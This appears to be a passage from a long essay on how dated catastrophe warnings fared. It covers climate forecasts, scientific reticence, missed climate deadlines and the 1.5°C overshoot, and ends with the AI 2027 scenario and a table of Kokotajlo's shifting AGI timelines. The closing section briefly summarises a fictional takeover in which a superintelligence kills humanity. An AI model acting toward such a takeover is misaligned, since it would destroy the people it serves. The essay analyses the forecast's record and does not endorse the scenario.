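Weather is part of the explanation. Velicogna and colleagues attribute Greenland's slowdown to a run of colder summers, and found that Antarctica's losses paused between 2019 and 2024 because more snow fell. The glaciers flowing into the Amundsen Sea, in West Antarctica, still lost an average of 124 billion tonnes a year. Hansen had reasonably argued in 2017 that swings in snowfall made the net figures a poor guide, and that the flow of ice off the edges of the sheets would show the trend better. Those swings could hide a real acceleration for a few decades. But even West Antarctica's net loss doubled only once,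 in the 2000s, from 64 to 129 billion tonnes a year, and it was down to 94 billion in 2017–2020.

By 2017 Hansen was allowing for doubling times of ten to twenty years and a sea-level rise of several metres within 50 to 150 years. The slow end of that range implies 1.4 cm for 2015–2025, which is still above the measurements but much harder to rule out. Meteorological Technology International reports that the IPCC projects 15 to 27 cm from the ice sheets by the end of the century if losses continue on their recent track.

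### Erring on the side of least drama

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues turned Hansen's suspicion and anecdotes into a testable hypothesis. They proposed that scientists demand more evidence for dramatic or alarming conclusions than for mild ones, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". If they are right, climate forecasts should be too low more often than too high.

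A scientist who simply hates being wrong has as much reason to fear a forecast that is too low as one that is too high. One who stays close to colleagues' estimates will land near the middle, sometimes above and sometimes below. Brysse and colleagues thought neither habit could produce errors mostly in one direction, so scientists must fear overprediction in particular.

Some of that fear comes from what happened to Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC chapter that attributed global warming to human activity in 1995. The fossil fuel industry vilified him for it. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, told Brysse that the episode had made later authors much more cautious. But the IPCC draws its authors from all over the world, and Brysse and colleagues doubted that attacks concentrated in the United States could explain the whole pattern.

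They put more weight on the values of science itself. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, and it is hard to forecast a catastrophe without emotion. The customary 95% threshold for statistical significance also favors understatement, because it guards against reporting effects that don't exist at the risk of missing some real ones. That is sensible for most research, but less so when a missed effect could flood a city.

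Brysse and colleagues use the extinction of the dinosaurs to show that the habit of understatement doesn't need political pressure. Many palaeontologists in the 1980s resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, although no industry stood to lose from it. Dale Russell, a palaeontologist involved in the debate, explained that a colleague faced with a catastrophic explanation would probably prefer whichever hypothesis satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". The example is good, but geologists have particularly disliked catastrophic explanations since the nineteenth century, when such explanations were associated with Noah's flood. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that physicists and chemists, who do much of climate science, don't share that history.

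Their ozone case involves a dated warning. In February 1992, NASA announced that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Its scientists had found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, a chemical that destroys ozone when sunlight returns after the polar winter. But the reactions also need clouds that form only in extreme cold, and the rest of the winter was warmer than expected, so no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* ran an editorial headed "NASA cries wolf on ozone", and a scientist at another government agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said there would be no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell."

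The chemistry was right, and a long cold spell did produce an Arctic ozone hole in the winter of 2010–2011. But NASA had overpredicted in 1992. The episode is evidence that scientists face consequences for a false alarm and become more careful afterwards, not an example of a forecast that was too low.

West Antarctica fits the hypothesis better. By the time the IPCC was writing its 2007 report, parts of the ice sheet were changing faster than any model had simulated. The report projected 18 to 59 cm of sea-level rise for the century, which included a small allowance for ice flow continuing at about its recent rate but left out any future acceleration. The IPCC could have used the models with a warning, made rough estimates by simpler methods, or presented its total as a probable minimum. Richard Alley, a glaciologist and one of the report's lead authors, said that many people had wanted them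 to extrapolate but "we dug our heels in", because they didn't know enough to give an answer.

The report stated the omission, but Hansen complained that hardly anyone noticed, because people repeat a figure more widely than its caveats, and newspapers reported that the IPCC had *reduced* its sea-level forecast. Within a few years, individual scientists were publishing estimates of up to two metres. Brysse and colleagues concluded that the report's authors had chosen an option "inherently less alarming than the available alternatives", and suggested that groups writing by consensus may be more cautious than the same scientists would be alone.

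They also wrote that it was too early to tell whether the 2007 range was too low. So far, Alley's view has held up. The ice sheets have kept losing ice at roughly the pace of the late 2000s, and extrapolating the acceleration of those years would have produced a less accurate forecast.

### How the old forecasts turned out

Brysse and colleagues relied most on figures from a 2007 comparison by Stefan Rahmstorf and others. The IPCC's 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. The world warmed by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, which was within the IPCC's range but towards the top. A larger review in 2009, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, also found that temperature was in line with the projections and that the sea had risen faster than projected. It added that Arctic sea ice had shrunk in the summer of 2007 to well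 below the IPCC's worst case.

Brysse and colleagues also counted it as an understatement that the IPCC's projections had left out the greenhouse gases that frozen ground would release as it thawed. Frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The researchers found no understatement on hurricanes, where the IPCC had been slightly more forceful than a later panel of ten experts.

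This is a small sample, as they said. The 2007 and 2009 studies in it used largely the same observations, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. Most of the evidence for a tendency to underestimate comes from one quantity, sea level, in one report.

According to Brysse and colleagues, Roger Pielke Jr. found in 2008 that the IPCC's first report, from 1990, had projected more warming and more sea-level rise than then occurred. Two of the next three reports projected too little sea-level rise, and the three together were about right on temperature. Brysse and colleagues read this as support for their hypothesis, because the three later reports show either no bias or a bias towards underestimation. But the hypothesis is about habits that are much older than the IPCC. If those habits govern forecasts, the first report ought to show them too, yet it overestimated both warming and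 sea-level rise. IPCC scientists may have grown more careful after overestimating once, as NASA did with ozone, but nobody has shown this.

Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports a longer test, of the IPCC's second report, from 1996. Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf compared its projections with three decades of satellite data. The IPCC's most likely figure was a rise of almost 8 cm in 30 years, and the sea rose 9 cm. Törnqvist was "quite amazed" at how well such crude models had done. However, the IPCC had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 cm for the total to be so close.

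The 1996 report did better on sea level than the 2001 report. Pielke had already remarked that newer predictions were not obviously better than older ones. The ice sheets remain the part that scientists have most clearly underestimated. This is because they knew little in the mid-1990s about how warm seawater melts Antarctic ice from below, and because Greenland's glaciers have flowed into the ocean faster than scientists expected.

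More recent sea-level projections don't show the same tendency to underestimate. Camargo and colleagues, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, filtered out natural swings and found that projections agreed with observations across 96% of the ocean. The projections tended to be too high for the part of the rise that comes from added water, including melting ice.

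Recent estimates of human-caused warming are higher than the IPCC's 2018 figures implied. At the 0.2°C a decade that the IPCC gave then, warming would have reached nearly 1.2°C by 2025. Forster and colleagues put it at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by 0.27°C a decade. Some of the gap may come from new estimates of past warming, but Forster and colleagues also report that warming has sped up because of record emissions and a decline in the air pollution that reflects sunlight. At that pace, human-caused warming reaches 1.5°C in about 2030. That is the earliest year in the IPCC's 2018 range, which assumed a constant rate of warming, and about ten years before the middle of the range.

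Hansen's record is mixed too. His 1981 paper correctly predicted that the 1980s would be the warmest decade yet measured and that the warming would stand out from natural variation in the 1990s. The computer model behind his 1988 testimony projected too much warming. In the model, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the world by 4.2°C, when the figure is probably nearer 3°C, and the real world reached one of the projected temperatures about five years late. Hansen knew the model was at the high end, but he could do only one set of runs.

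### Caution, or a preference for what can be calculated?

Gavin Schmidt, who objected to the twelve-year deadline, doesn't accept the charge of reticence either. In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, he called the examples "weak tea". He agreed that the IPCC had made missteps, but thought they came from a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning and had little to do with a distaste for drama. On this account, Alley and the other authors left out the ice sheets' acceleration because they couldn't calculate it, and would also have left out a reassuring effect they couldn't calculate. Schmidt thought NASA should have made it clearer that the ozone hole warning depended on the weather.

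He also pointed out that some scientists readily make dramatic claims. In the 2010s Peter Wadhams and Wieslaw Maslowski predicted that Arctic sea ice would soon vanish. Schmidt was among their critics, and says he objected because they had extended a curve without any physics to support it. He also thought another group's 2008 prediction of imminent global cooling was poorly founded. If climate scientists were hostile only to alarming claims, they should have been more receptive to the cooling forecast. But the two cases don't settle the matter, because sudden cooling would also have been dramatic.

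Schmidt also objects to how people use the idea of scientific reticence. Anyone with a dramatic theory of catastrophe can dismiss the experts who reject it as too timid to admit the truth, and can treat their denials as more timidity. He gives examples of catastrophes that scientists have good grounds to rule out, such as an imminent release of methane large enough to change the global climate. He notes that the Arctic has been warmer than it is now without such a release.

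In a reply to the post, a climate scientist signing as "stefan" thought that Wadhams and Maslowski were exceptions. He wrote that scientists have lived all their lives in a stable world and find it hard to believe in a very different one, and that those who take bold positions risk ridicule from colleagues. He also suspected that writing by consensus favours the lowest common denominator. Another commenter, Urs Neu, accepted that scientists leave out what their models can't handle, and said this was the problem, because a worst case built only from what they can calculate may not be the true worst case.

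Neu's point narrows the disagreement a good deal. Schmidt and Brysse disagree about why the IPCC left out collapsing ice and thawing ground, but they needn't disagree about the effect, since leaving out either one makes a forecast milder. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall can ignore the motive and ask what the forecast leaves out. But the motive matters to anyone who wants to raise all official forecasts. If Schmidt is right, a correction makes sense only where forecasters have left something out, not for a well-understood quantity like global temperature.

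Schmidt also considered whether scientists play down the worst cases on purpose because they think frightened people give up. He found little evidence that they do, and doubted that anybody knows enough about the effects of communication to do it well.

### The estimate and the telling

People who accuse scientists of understatement can mean that the scientists' best estimate is too low, or that the estimate is sound but the scientists tell the public something milder. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, complained that both Hansen and those who warned against crying wolf had treated reticence as a question of style, when it also affects the substance of the work. Measurements can show that an estimate is too low, but showing that scientists tell the public less than they believe requires evidence of what they believe.

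The evidence that climate scientists' estimates have been too low is fairly good for ice sheets up to about 2007 and weak for most other things. Oreskes and Lewandowsky made a stronger claim, that projections of key indicators had been "skewed towards the low end of actual events". That fairly summarized the studies that Oreskes and her colleagues had collected in 2013, but the 1990 report, the thirty-year check of the 1996 report and the flat ice losses since then are all evidence against a general tendency to underestimate.

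The evidence about what scientists tell the public is more direct but much thinner. Besides the remarks at Amherst, it consists mostly of interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse in 2009 that for many of the IPCC's scenarios the scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report." He put this down to a "crying wolf principle", by which people stop believing anyone who raises the alarm too often. Harris said that each IPCC report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. Both knew the work from the inside, but they were speaking from memory to researchers who had a hypothesis, and neither said how large the gap was.

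Oreskes and Lewandowsky add a case in which the wording was at fault. People who rejected climate science claimed that global warming had stopped, and climate scientists answering them began to write about a "pause" or "hiatus" themselves, although their estimate of the danger had not changed. Oreskes and Lewandowsky argue that the evidence never supported the claim that warming had stopped.

Scientists may also stay silent because they disagree, and Hansen came to allow for this. In 2016 he and his co-authors warned in a paper that even 2°C of warming was dangerous and that the sea could rise by several metres within 50 to 150 years. A leading science reporter decided not to cover the paper after five of six experts advised against it. Hansen wrote that reticence might have played a part, but "I am not convinced that it is the whole story." He thought it unlikely that recognised experts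 were overlooking the available evidence. The simplest explanation is that they had considered it and thought his timing was wrong, and the satellite record since then has given them no reason to change their minds.

The lawyer's question would be easy to answer today, at least in part. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (Stokes and colleagues, 2025) describes a period about 125,000 years ago when the world was only 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times and the sea was probably several metres higher than now. This supports Hansen's view of how much ice a slightly warmer world can eventually lose. It doesn't show how soon the loss would happen, and the date was always the weakest part of his warning.

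Oreskes and Lewandowsky advise scientists to be "neither conservative nor adventurous but to be accurate", which is hard to do when nobody can calculate the answer. In 2007 Hansen suggested something more practical. The IPCC should stay cautious, he thought, because governments trust it for its caution, and the US National Academy of Sciences should write a separate report on the ice sheets in plain language, including the caveats.

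In 2021 the IPCC raised its sea-level projections again and, as RealClimate (2021) reported, added a high-end case in which very high emissions bring a rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150. Hansen's example reached five metres about 55 years earlier. The IPCC wrote that such a rise "cannot be ruled out". Its chart of the projections, *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900*, shows the high-end case as a dashed line, separate from the shaded likely ranges, and in the caption the IPCC warns of low confidence in projections of the ice-sheet processes behind it.

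## What happened when climate dates passed?

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) of Carnegie Mellon University studied 79 predictions of climate-caused catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 predictions (61%) had passed, and none of those catastrophes had happened. They think such a record undermines trust in climate science. Their study is the closest thing to a tally of how climate deadlines turned out, so its scoring method matters.

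### Seventy-nine predictions

Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) reports that about 43% of the forecasts studied mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and non-scientists in fewer than half. Forecasts that omitted it also turned up more search results, which led Rode and Fischbeck to suggest that the media are biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Hansen had complained that scientists load their papers with caveats. If Rode and Fischbeck are right, scientists do add them, but the public mostly hears from people who leave them out.

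Fame could produce the same pattern, because a prince or a former vice president gets more coverage than a glaciologist no matter how each words a warning.

The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years ahead, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years ahead. The university summarized this as "the apocalypse is always about 20 years out." But 11 forecasts are too few to show what was normal before 2000, and the later average is misleading. It probably mixes short deadlines with distant forecasts, so perhaps few forecasters said "twenty years." At most 11 of the 48 expired forecasts came from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones had expired too, and those 37 can't have looked more than about 20 years ahead. If they averaged nine years, for example, the other 31 would have to average about 35 for all 68 to average 21.

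The 100% failure rate is less informative than it looks, because nobody could have recorded an apocalyptic prediction that came true. Rode and Fischbeck acknowledge that people can observe such forecasts "only in their failure". Their collection also excluded milder predictions, including any that came true. *Thirty Failed Climate Forecasts (optimism please)* (Bradley, 2026), a post on a free-market energy blog, reproduces a list of 30 effects of climate change that scientists predicted and have since observed, such as worse heatwaves and warmer oceans. That list has the opposite bias, because its compiler included only successes.

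Statisticians call a version of this problem the "forecaster's dilemma". As TerraDaily reports, if people check forecasts only after a disaster has happened, predicting disaster every time becomes a good strategy. If people instead check only predictions of disaster, in a world that has so far survived, someone who never warned of anything has the best record. The statisticians' remedy is to have forecasters give probabilities for the whole range of outcomes and to score all of them.

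The 48 failures also aren't independent evidence, because they all concern one planet over overlapping decades. Suppose each warning had meant a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all 48 failing would be 0.6%. If the same unknown fact about the climate decided all of them, it would be 90%. This doesn't excuse forecasters who claimed near certainty, as the biologist Paul Ehrlich did.

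Rode and Fischbeck's treatment of conditional warnings is a more serious problem. In 2006 Al Gore, the former US vice president, said that without drastic measures within ten years the world would reach a point of no return. That deadline passed in 2016, but Gore had not predicted that anything visible would happen then. A point of no return could pass unnoticed, and the damage might take decades to appear. The university calls Prince Charles, now King Charles III, a serial failed forecaster, although it also says that his warnings of collapse applied "if actions were not taken". Nobody could tell in 2020 whether such a warning had been right, which is a weakness in the warning but doesn't show that it was wrong.

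In *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions*, Rode and Fischbeck (2019) say they gathered statements by public figures from online sources and internet searches. Such searches favour statements that spread widely. If unhedged forecasts spread further, as Rode and Fischbeck found, the sample contains too many of them.

Their claim about trust is untested. Fischbeck said that after seeing many failures, "I may be unwilling to take future forecasts seriously," but they counted forecasts and search results, which can't show whether audiences reacted that way. Their practical advice doesn't depend on this claim. They want climate scientists to regularly make smaller, shorter-term predictions with stated uncertainty, so that people can learn how accurate each forecaster is before deciding whether to believe the big predictions.

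### Back to the original words

Whether a climate warning proved wrong depends on its wording. In June 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN's climate secretariat during the Paris negotiations, published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in *Nature* with five co-authors. They wrote that if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" (Figueres, Schellnhuber and colleagues, 2017). They estimated that people could still emit between 150 and 1,050 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on the goal and the method. At 41 billion tonnes a year, that would last from four to about 26 years. They chose 2020 because starting to cut emissions later would leave too little time for a gradual decline.

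They also set targets for 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) checked them three years later, using the latest data then available:

| Target for 2020 | Latest figure in June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019 |
| Electric vehicles make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
| Cities upgrade at least 3% of buildings a year to near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% renovated in any way in 2019 |
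| $1 trillion a year goes to climate action | $546 billion in 2018 |
| Green bond issues exceed $810 billion a year | Perhaps $255 billion in 2019 |

Other targets, such as plans from heavy industry, were too vague to check or had little to do with actual emissions. Some goals had been hard to reach from the start. Carbon Brief's *Mission 2020* warned in 2017 that the electric vehicle goal would be very challenging. Emissions did fall in 2020, but only because the pandemic had slowed the world economy, and they were already rebounding by June.

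Governments missed this deadline for action, but the forecast attached to it has held up rather well. Emissions did not go into a lasting decline after 2020, and by 2026 the UN had concluded that the world could no longer avoid passing 1.5°C. Paris's other goal, to stay well below 2°C, is still possible. Yet *A Short History Of Climate Alarm*, by Net Zero Watch, a British group that campaigns against net-zero policies, lists the essay among the alarms that came to nothing. It says that Figueres "gave us another three years' breathing space" and that this deadline "ran out too", which blames the forecaster for the governments' failure to act.

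Coverage also dropped the essay's caution as it spread. IFLScience's *We Only Have Three Years To Prevent Climate Catastrophe* left out "almost" and said that the Paris goals would be "unattainable". But Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who co-wrote the essay, had encouraged such drama. In 2017 he said that the world "may be fatally wounded by negligence until 2020". DW's *Will it soon be too late to save the climate?* (2019) traced that remark through later coverage.

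In *Less Than 100 Months to Act*, a speech given in Brazil in March 2009, Prince Charles said that the best projections gave people under a hundred months "to alter our behaviour before we risk catastrophic climate change". In London that July, in *Facing the Future*, he said that 96 months remained. Both counts end in July 2017. But in London he misquoted his earlier speech, saying he had told the Brazilians that they had a hundred months "to take the necessary steps to avert irretrievable climate and ecosystem collapse". This changed a deadline for avoiding the risk of catastrophe into a deadline for avoiding collapse itself.

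When the hundred months ran out, the Washington Examiner's *Apocalypse Now* quoted the Brazilian speech accurately but misread it, describing the end of the period as the moment when "the reckoning was to be upon us". The speaker had set a deadline for changing behaviour. The world did not meet it, and the consequence he warned of was too vague for anyone to test.

Prince Charles's later dates make him harder to defend. Net Zero Watch lists his July 2015 warning that 35 years were left. In July 2019 he told Commonwealth foreign ministers that the next 18 months would decide whether people could keep climate change to "survivable levels". EcoNews' *Prince Charles warns Commonwealth on climate change, ‘18 months to save world’* explains that he meant a series of critical meetings that would set the agenda for the coming decade. The Week's *Prince Charles* carried the headline "we have 18 months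 to save human race". The headline goes further than the remark, but a listener who had heard all four figures could reasonably wonder which one he meant.

The hundred months probably came from a British campaign. In 2008 Andrew Simms of the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, wrote that in 100 months, "if we are lucky", the world "could reach a tipping point for the beginnings of runaway climate change". Tax Research UK reproduced the passage at the time. "If we are lucky" meant that the tipping point might come even sooner. Halfway through the countdown, the campaign's founders held an event at the Hay Festival, with much milder publicity that described the deadline as the time before the balance of risk "potentially shifts against us". The slogan worked as a deadline for action, but this claim about odds can't be scored as a forecast, because nobody could have seen the odds shift when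 the months ran out at the end of 2016.

Predictions of an ice-free Arctic are different because satellites measure sea ice every day. Critics of climate policy attribute a failed date to Gore but disagree about which one. The Washington Examiner's *Goose eggs* (2019) says he predicted in 2008 that the ice would be gone by 2013. In the same paper's *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century* (2019), the campaigner Myron Ebell says Gore said in 2009 that the North Pole would be completely ice-free in five years. Gore actually told the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009 that there was a 75% chance of the ice cap being gone "during some of the summer months" within five to seven years. He attributed the figure to the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski, who told *The Times* that he would never give such an exact probability.

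Leaving out the 75% and the summer months made Gore's remark sound more foolish than it was, but the forecast behind it was still wrong. In 2012 Maslowski and his colleagues projected from recent ice loss that the Arctic Ocean would be nearly ice-free in summer by 2016, give or take three years. "Nearly ice-free" usually means less than 1 million square kilometres of ice. In 2019, the last year of that range, the Arctic had more than 4 million at its lowest point.

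The worst error was in the IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change, which said that the chance of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high" if warming continued at the current rate. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's views. An earlier study had projected that most glaciers outside the polar regions would be gone by 2350, so someone may also have miscopied 2350 as 2035. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the claim was poorly substantiated and that its authors had not followed its review procedures.

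This forecast was wrong, and scientists corrected it 25 years before its date. The episode also fits poorly with the theory that scientists err on the side of least drama, because a dramatic claim got into an IPCC report on much weaker evidence than the panel normally requires.

### What opponents did with the dates

On 18 September 2019, just before a global climate strike, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, published a collection of failed predictions. Ebell, who ran the institute's energy and environment centre, compiled it with Steven Milloy. *Goose eggs* reports that they cited 30 predictions and concluded that none of those already due had come true. They also complained, fairly, that the media report such predictions enthusiastically and seldom go back to check them.

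The examples don't have much in common. The compilers put Ehrlich's forecast of famines by 1975 beside a NASA scientist's prediction of an ice age by 2021, a claim that the Maldives would be under water by 2018, and Prince Charles's 96-month deadline. The ice age was not yet due when the list appeared. Ehrlich's forecast was about population and food, so its failure is a good reason to distrust Ehrlich but has no bearing on how much carbon dioxide warms the planet.

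Ebell went further in an op-ed two days later, writing that "Every prediction with a date attached has not happened." That is false, as Hansen's 1981 forecast of a record-warm decade and the IPCC's 1996 sea-level projection show. Ebell then asked whether there was any reason to believe the current prophecies. His list mixes scientists, politicians and a prince, so answering him requires looking at the record of the people and methods behind each forecast.

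Others used the list to argue against particular policies. In the syndicated newspaper column *Idiotic Environmental Predictions*, the economist Williams (2019) asked readers how many restrictions and taxes they would have wanted at the time to avoid the predicted calamities. The Washington Free Beacon's *Decades of Failed Eco-Pocalypse Predictions* contrasted the list with Greta Thunberg's testimony to Congress that day and accused leading Democrats of panicking.

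Lists like this show that missed dates give opponents material, but they don't show that the dates turned anyone into an opponent. Ebell, Milloy and Williams were arguing against climate regulation long before 2019. To show that missed dates caused distrust, a researcher would have to survey people before and after a well-known date and find that those who had believed the warning had lost trust.

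The closest evidence comes from Climategate, a scandal that broke two months before the IPCC admitted its glacier error. In November 2009 hackers released more than a thousand emails between climate scientists, and critics said the emails showed misconduct. In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared American surveys from 2008 and 2010 and reported that belief in global warming and trust in scientists had both fallen. They found that the scandal had contributed, but that the loss of trust was mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. This suggests that bad news about scientists mostly affects people already inclined to doubt them. A missed date might have a similar effect, but the study did not test that.

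Legal Planet also warns that supporters may see no reason to keep trying if they believe a point of no return has passed. The passing of 1.5°C, the best-known number in climate politics, is now testing whether that happens.

### Passing 1.5°C

The world is passing this limit gradually. 2024 was the first full year above it, and Pearce (2026) reported that 2023 to 2025 was the first three-year period to average more than 1.5°C. But the Paris limit refers to a longer average. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science office, the world reaches it only when a twenty-year average exceeds 1.5°C. In early 2025 two studies in *Nature Climate Change* argued that 2024 probably fell within the first twenty-year period to average above that level. Nobody can confirm that from measurements alone until the period is over.

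In September 2026 the UN published a report on what it calls overshoot, in which warming rises above the 1.5°C limit and later falls back below it. Changemakr Asia's *A landmark UN report says the world will overshoot* (2026) summarises it as finding that warming will probably pass 1.5°C in 2030, twelve years after the IPCC report that inspired the slogan. The people who shortened the IPCC's range to its earliest year were therefore roughly right about when warming would reach 1.5°C, although the evidence in 2018 pointed to a later date. But emissions, which were meant to fall by almost half by 2030, have levelled off and not yet begun to fall in earnest.

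Advocates have changed their message accordingly. For years, small island states and campaigners used the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Tubiana was France's special representative for the summit that adopted the goal. In *Keeping to 1.5C of warming is no longer possible* (2026), she wrote that the remaining carbon budget would last roughly three years at current emissions and that governments should now limit the overshoot. The Tyndall Centre's *Limiting Overshoot* (2026) describes crossing the limit as something the world can still "limit, adapt to and return from". Palau's president, Surangel Whipps Jr, said that calls for greater ambition "are no longer enough".

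The new goal is much looser. In the IPCC's 2018 report, pathways with little or no overshoot exceeded 1.5°C by at most 0.1°C. The path the UN now describes peaks at 1.8°C, then uses carbon removal to return to 1.5°C or below this century. Dalban (2026), in *Limiting Global Warming to 1.5 Degrees Celsius Is No Longer Feasible*, reports an outcome of 1.7 to 1.8°C under the most optimistic scenario. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. By that estimate, getting from 1.8°C back to 1.5°C would mean removing roughly 670 billion tonnes, or about 16 years of emissions at the 2018 rate. At the £200 a tonne that Allen used, this would cost more than £130 trillion.

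Asayama and colleagues predicted in 2019 that politicians facing a deadline would let the temperature overshoot and count it as a success if the temperature later came down. Governments are now moving towards allowing the overshoot. That doesn't show the deadline caused this, since high emissions would have taken the world past 1.5°C even without one. So far, those describing the overshoot are not calling it a success. Researchers at IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, wrote that exceeding 1.5°C "requires more, not less climate action" and asked who should be held accountable for it. Chatham House's *The 1.5°C target will be missed* (2026) warns that adapting to a hotter world must not derail efforts to stop further warming.

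Mike Hulme, a geographer at the University of Cambridge and a long-standing critic of climate deadlines, thinks the 1.5°C target was a mistake. He has written that it "painted the world into a dangerous corner". When Grist (2025) asked him to explain, he said the target had been "99 percent impossible to achieve" from the start, and that everyone who understood the climate and the energy system knew it. He fears that people who took 1.5°C for a cliff edge will now think it is too late, and become cynical or stop paying attention.

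If Hulme is right about what experts knew, they were telling the public something more hopeful than they believed, which is the reverse of scientific reticence. But he gave no evidence of their private views, and the IPCC did publish pathways that stayed close to 1.5°C, though they required cuts that no government had planned. His prediction about cynicism is untested, as are the earlier warnings about crying wolf.

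Hulme's most useful example is the UN's sustainable development goals, which cover matters such as poverty, sanitation and education and are also due in 2030. He points out that nobody says only five years are left to achieve them, and that countries will simply carry on if they miss the date. A date can organise work without being a last chance. He would treat the move away from fossil fuels in the same way, with incentives to speed it up and no artificial deadlines. The comparison is imperfect because a country that builds its sewers five years late still gets sewers, whereas five more years of high emissions leave carbon dioxide in the air that somebody would have to remove.

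Defenders of the 1.5°C target reply that it helped even though the world is missing it. Changemakr Asia cites an estimate by Climate Action Tracker, a group that monitors national policies, that the Paris Agreement has lowered projected warming for 2100 from 3.6°C to 2.6°C. That is a large drop, but it is due to the whole agreement and surely in part to cheaper solar panels and batteries. The estimate can't show what a treaty with only the 2°C limit would have achieved. Even Hulme accepts that 1.5°C "may have had some mobilizing power initially".

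The legal argument for the number is stronger. In 2025 the International Court of Justice unanimously found that 1.5°C is "the parties' agreed primary temperature goal" under the Paris Agreement, according to the COP Universities Alliance. Governments that do less than they can may now face lawsuits. It would be much harder to build a case on the 1992 treaty's promise to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. The target can still be used this way after the temperature passes it. In Carbon Pulse's *We will always have Paris, even with the overshoot* (2026), the climate scientist Bill Hare expects the overshoot to increase the pressure on governments at future talks. Pearce thinks governments have lost the will to cut emissions. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly backed the ruling by a majority vote and called for efforts to hold warming to 1.5°C, less than four months before the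 UN reported that this was no longer possible.

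## How have dated AI warnings fared?

The AI warning most like "twelve years left" is *AI 2027*, a scenario of superhuman AI that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Newspapers dropped its qualifications, as they had dropped the IPCC's. Well before 2027 began, opponents said that events had refuted it. Meanwhile, the authors moved their dates several years later, then earlier. In November 2026 they again expected the scenario's central event to happen in 2027.

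### A title that was already out of date

The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2025, AI assistants fail at simple errands, but during 2027 their successors take over OpenBrain's programming and then its research. By the end of that year the company has a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at practically everything. In one of the scenario's two endings, the developers slow down in time. In the other, they race on, and by mid-2030 the AI has killed everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres.

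Kokotajlo and colleagues built the story from trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They still called the task "impossible" and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go.

Kokotajlo's median estimate had slipped to 2028 by the day of publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explained that the story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and because the date "would be annoying to change". Alexander's own median was later, and he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly than in the story.

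### Eight years of one forecaster's dates

Few people who issue dated warnings keep a public list of their earlier dates. The AI Futures Project published one for Kokotajlo in January 2026. It has to be read with care, because he wasn't always forecasting the same thing:

| When Kokotajlo gave it | Median | Milestone | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Machines as intelligent as people | 52 |
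| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Machines as intelligent as people | 30 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | "Point of no return" | 9½ |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Not specified | 8 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Not specified | 4½ |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 3½ |
| January 2025 | 2027 | AGI | 2½ |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Intelligence explosion | 3 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | 4½ |
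| November 2025 | About 2030 | Not specified | 4½ |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 5 |

The first two medians are guesses made with hindsight. Kokotajlo had given only a 30% and then a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the group worked out roughly what median each implied. The last column counts to the middle of the median year unless Kokotajlo gave a more exact date.

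The largest change came in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, when the date moved about twenty years closer within a year. The next largest, relative to the time left, came in 2025, and it was a real change of mind regardless of how newspapers then used it. Between January 2025 and January 2026, his median moved later by about three and a half years, and the expected wait doubled from two and a half years to five.

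The predicted wait was slightly longer in January 2026 than in December 2022. Carnegie Mellon's complaint about climate forecasts, that the apocalypse is always about twenty years out, would be a fair criticism of the forecasts from those three years if "twenty" were changed to "five". It doesn't fit the whole record, in which the wait fell from 52 years to five.

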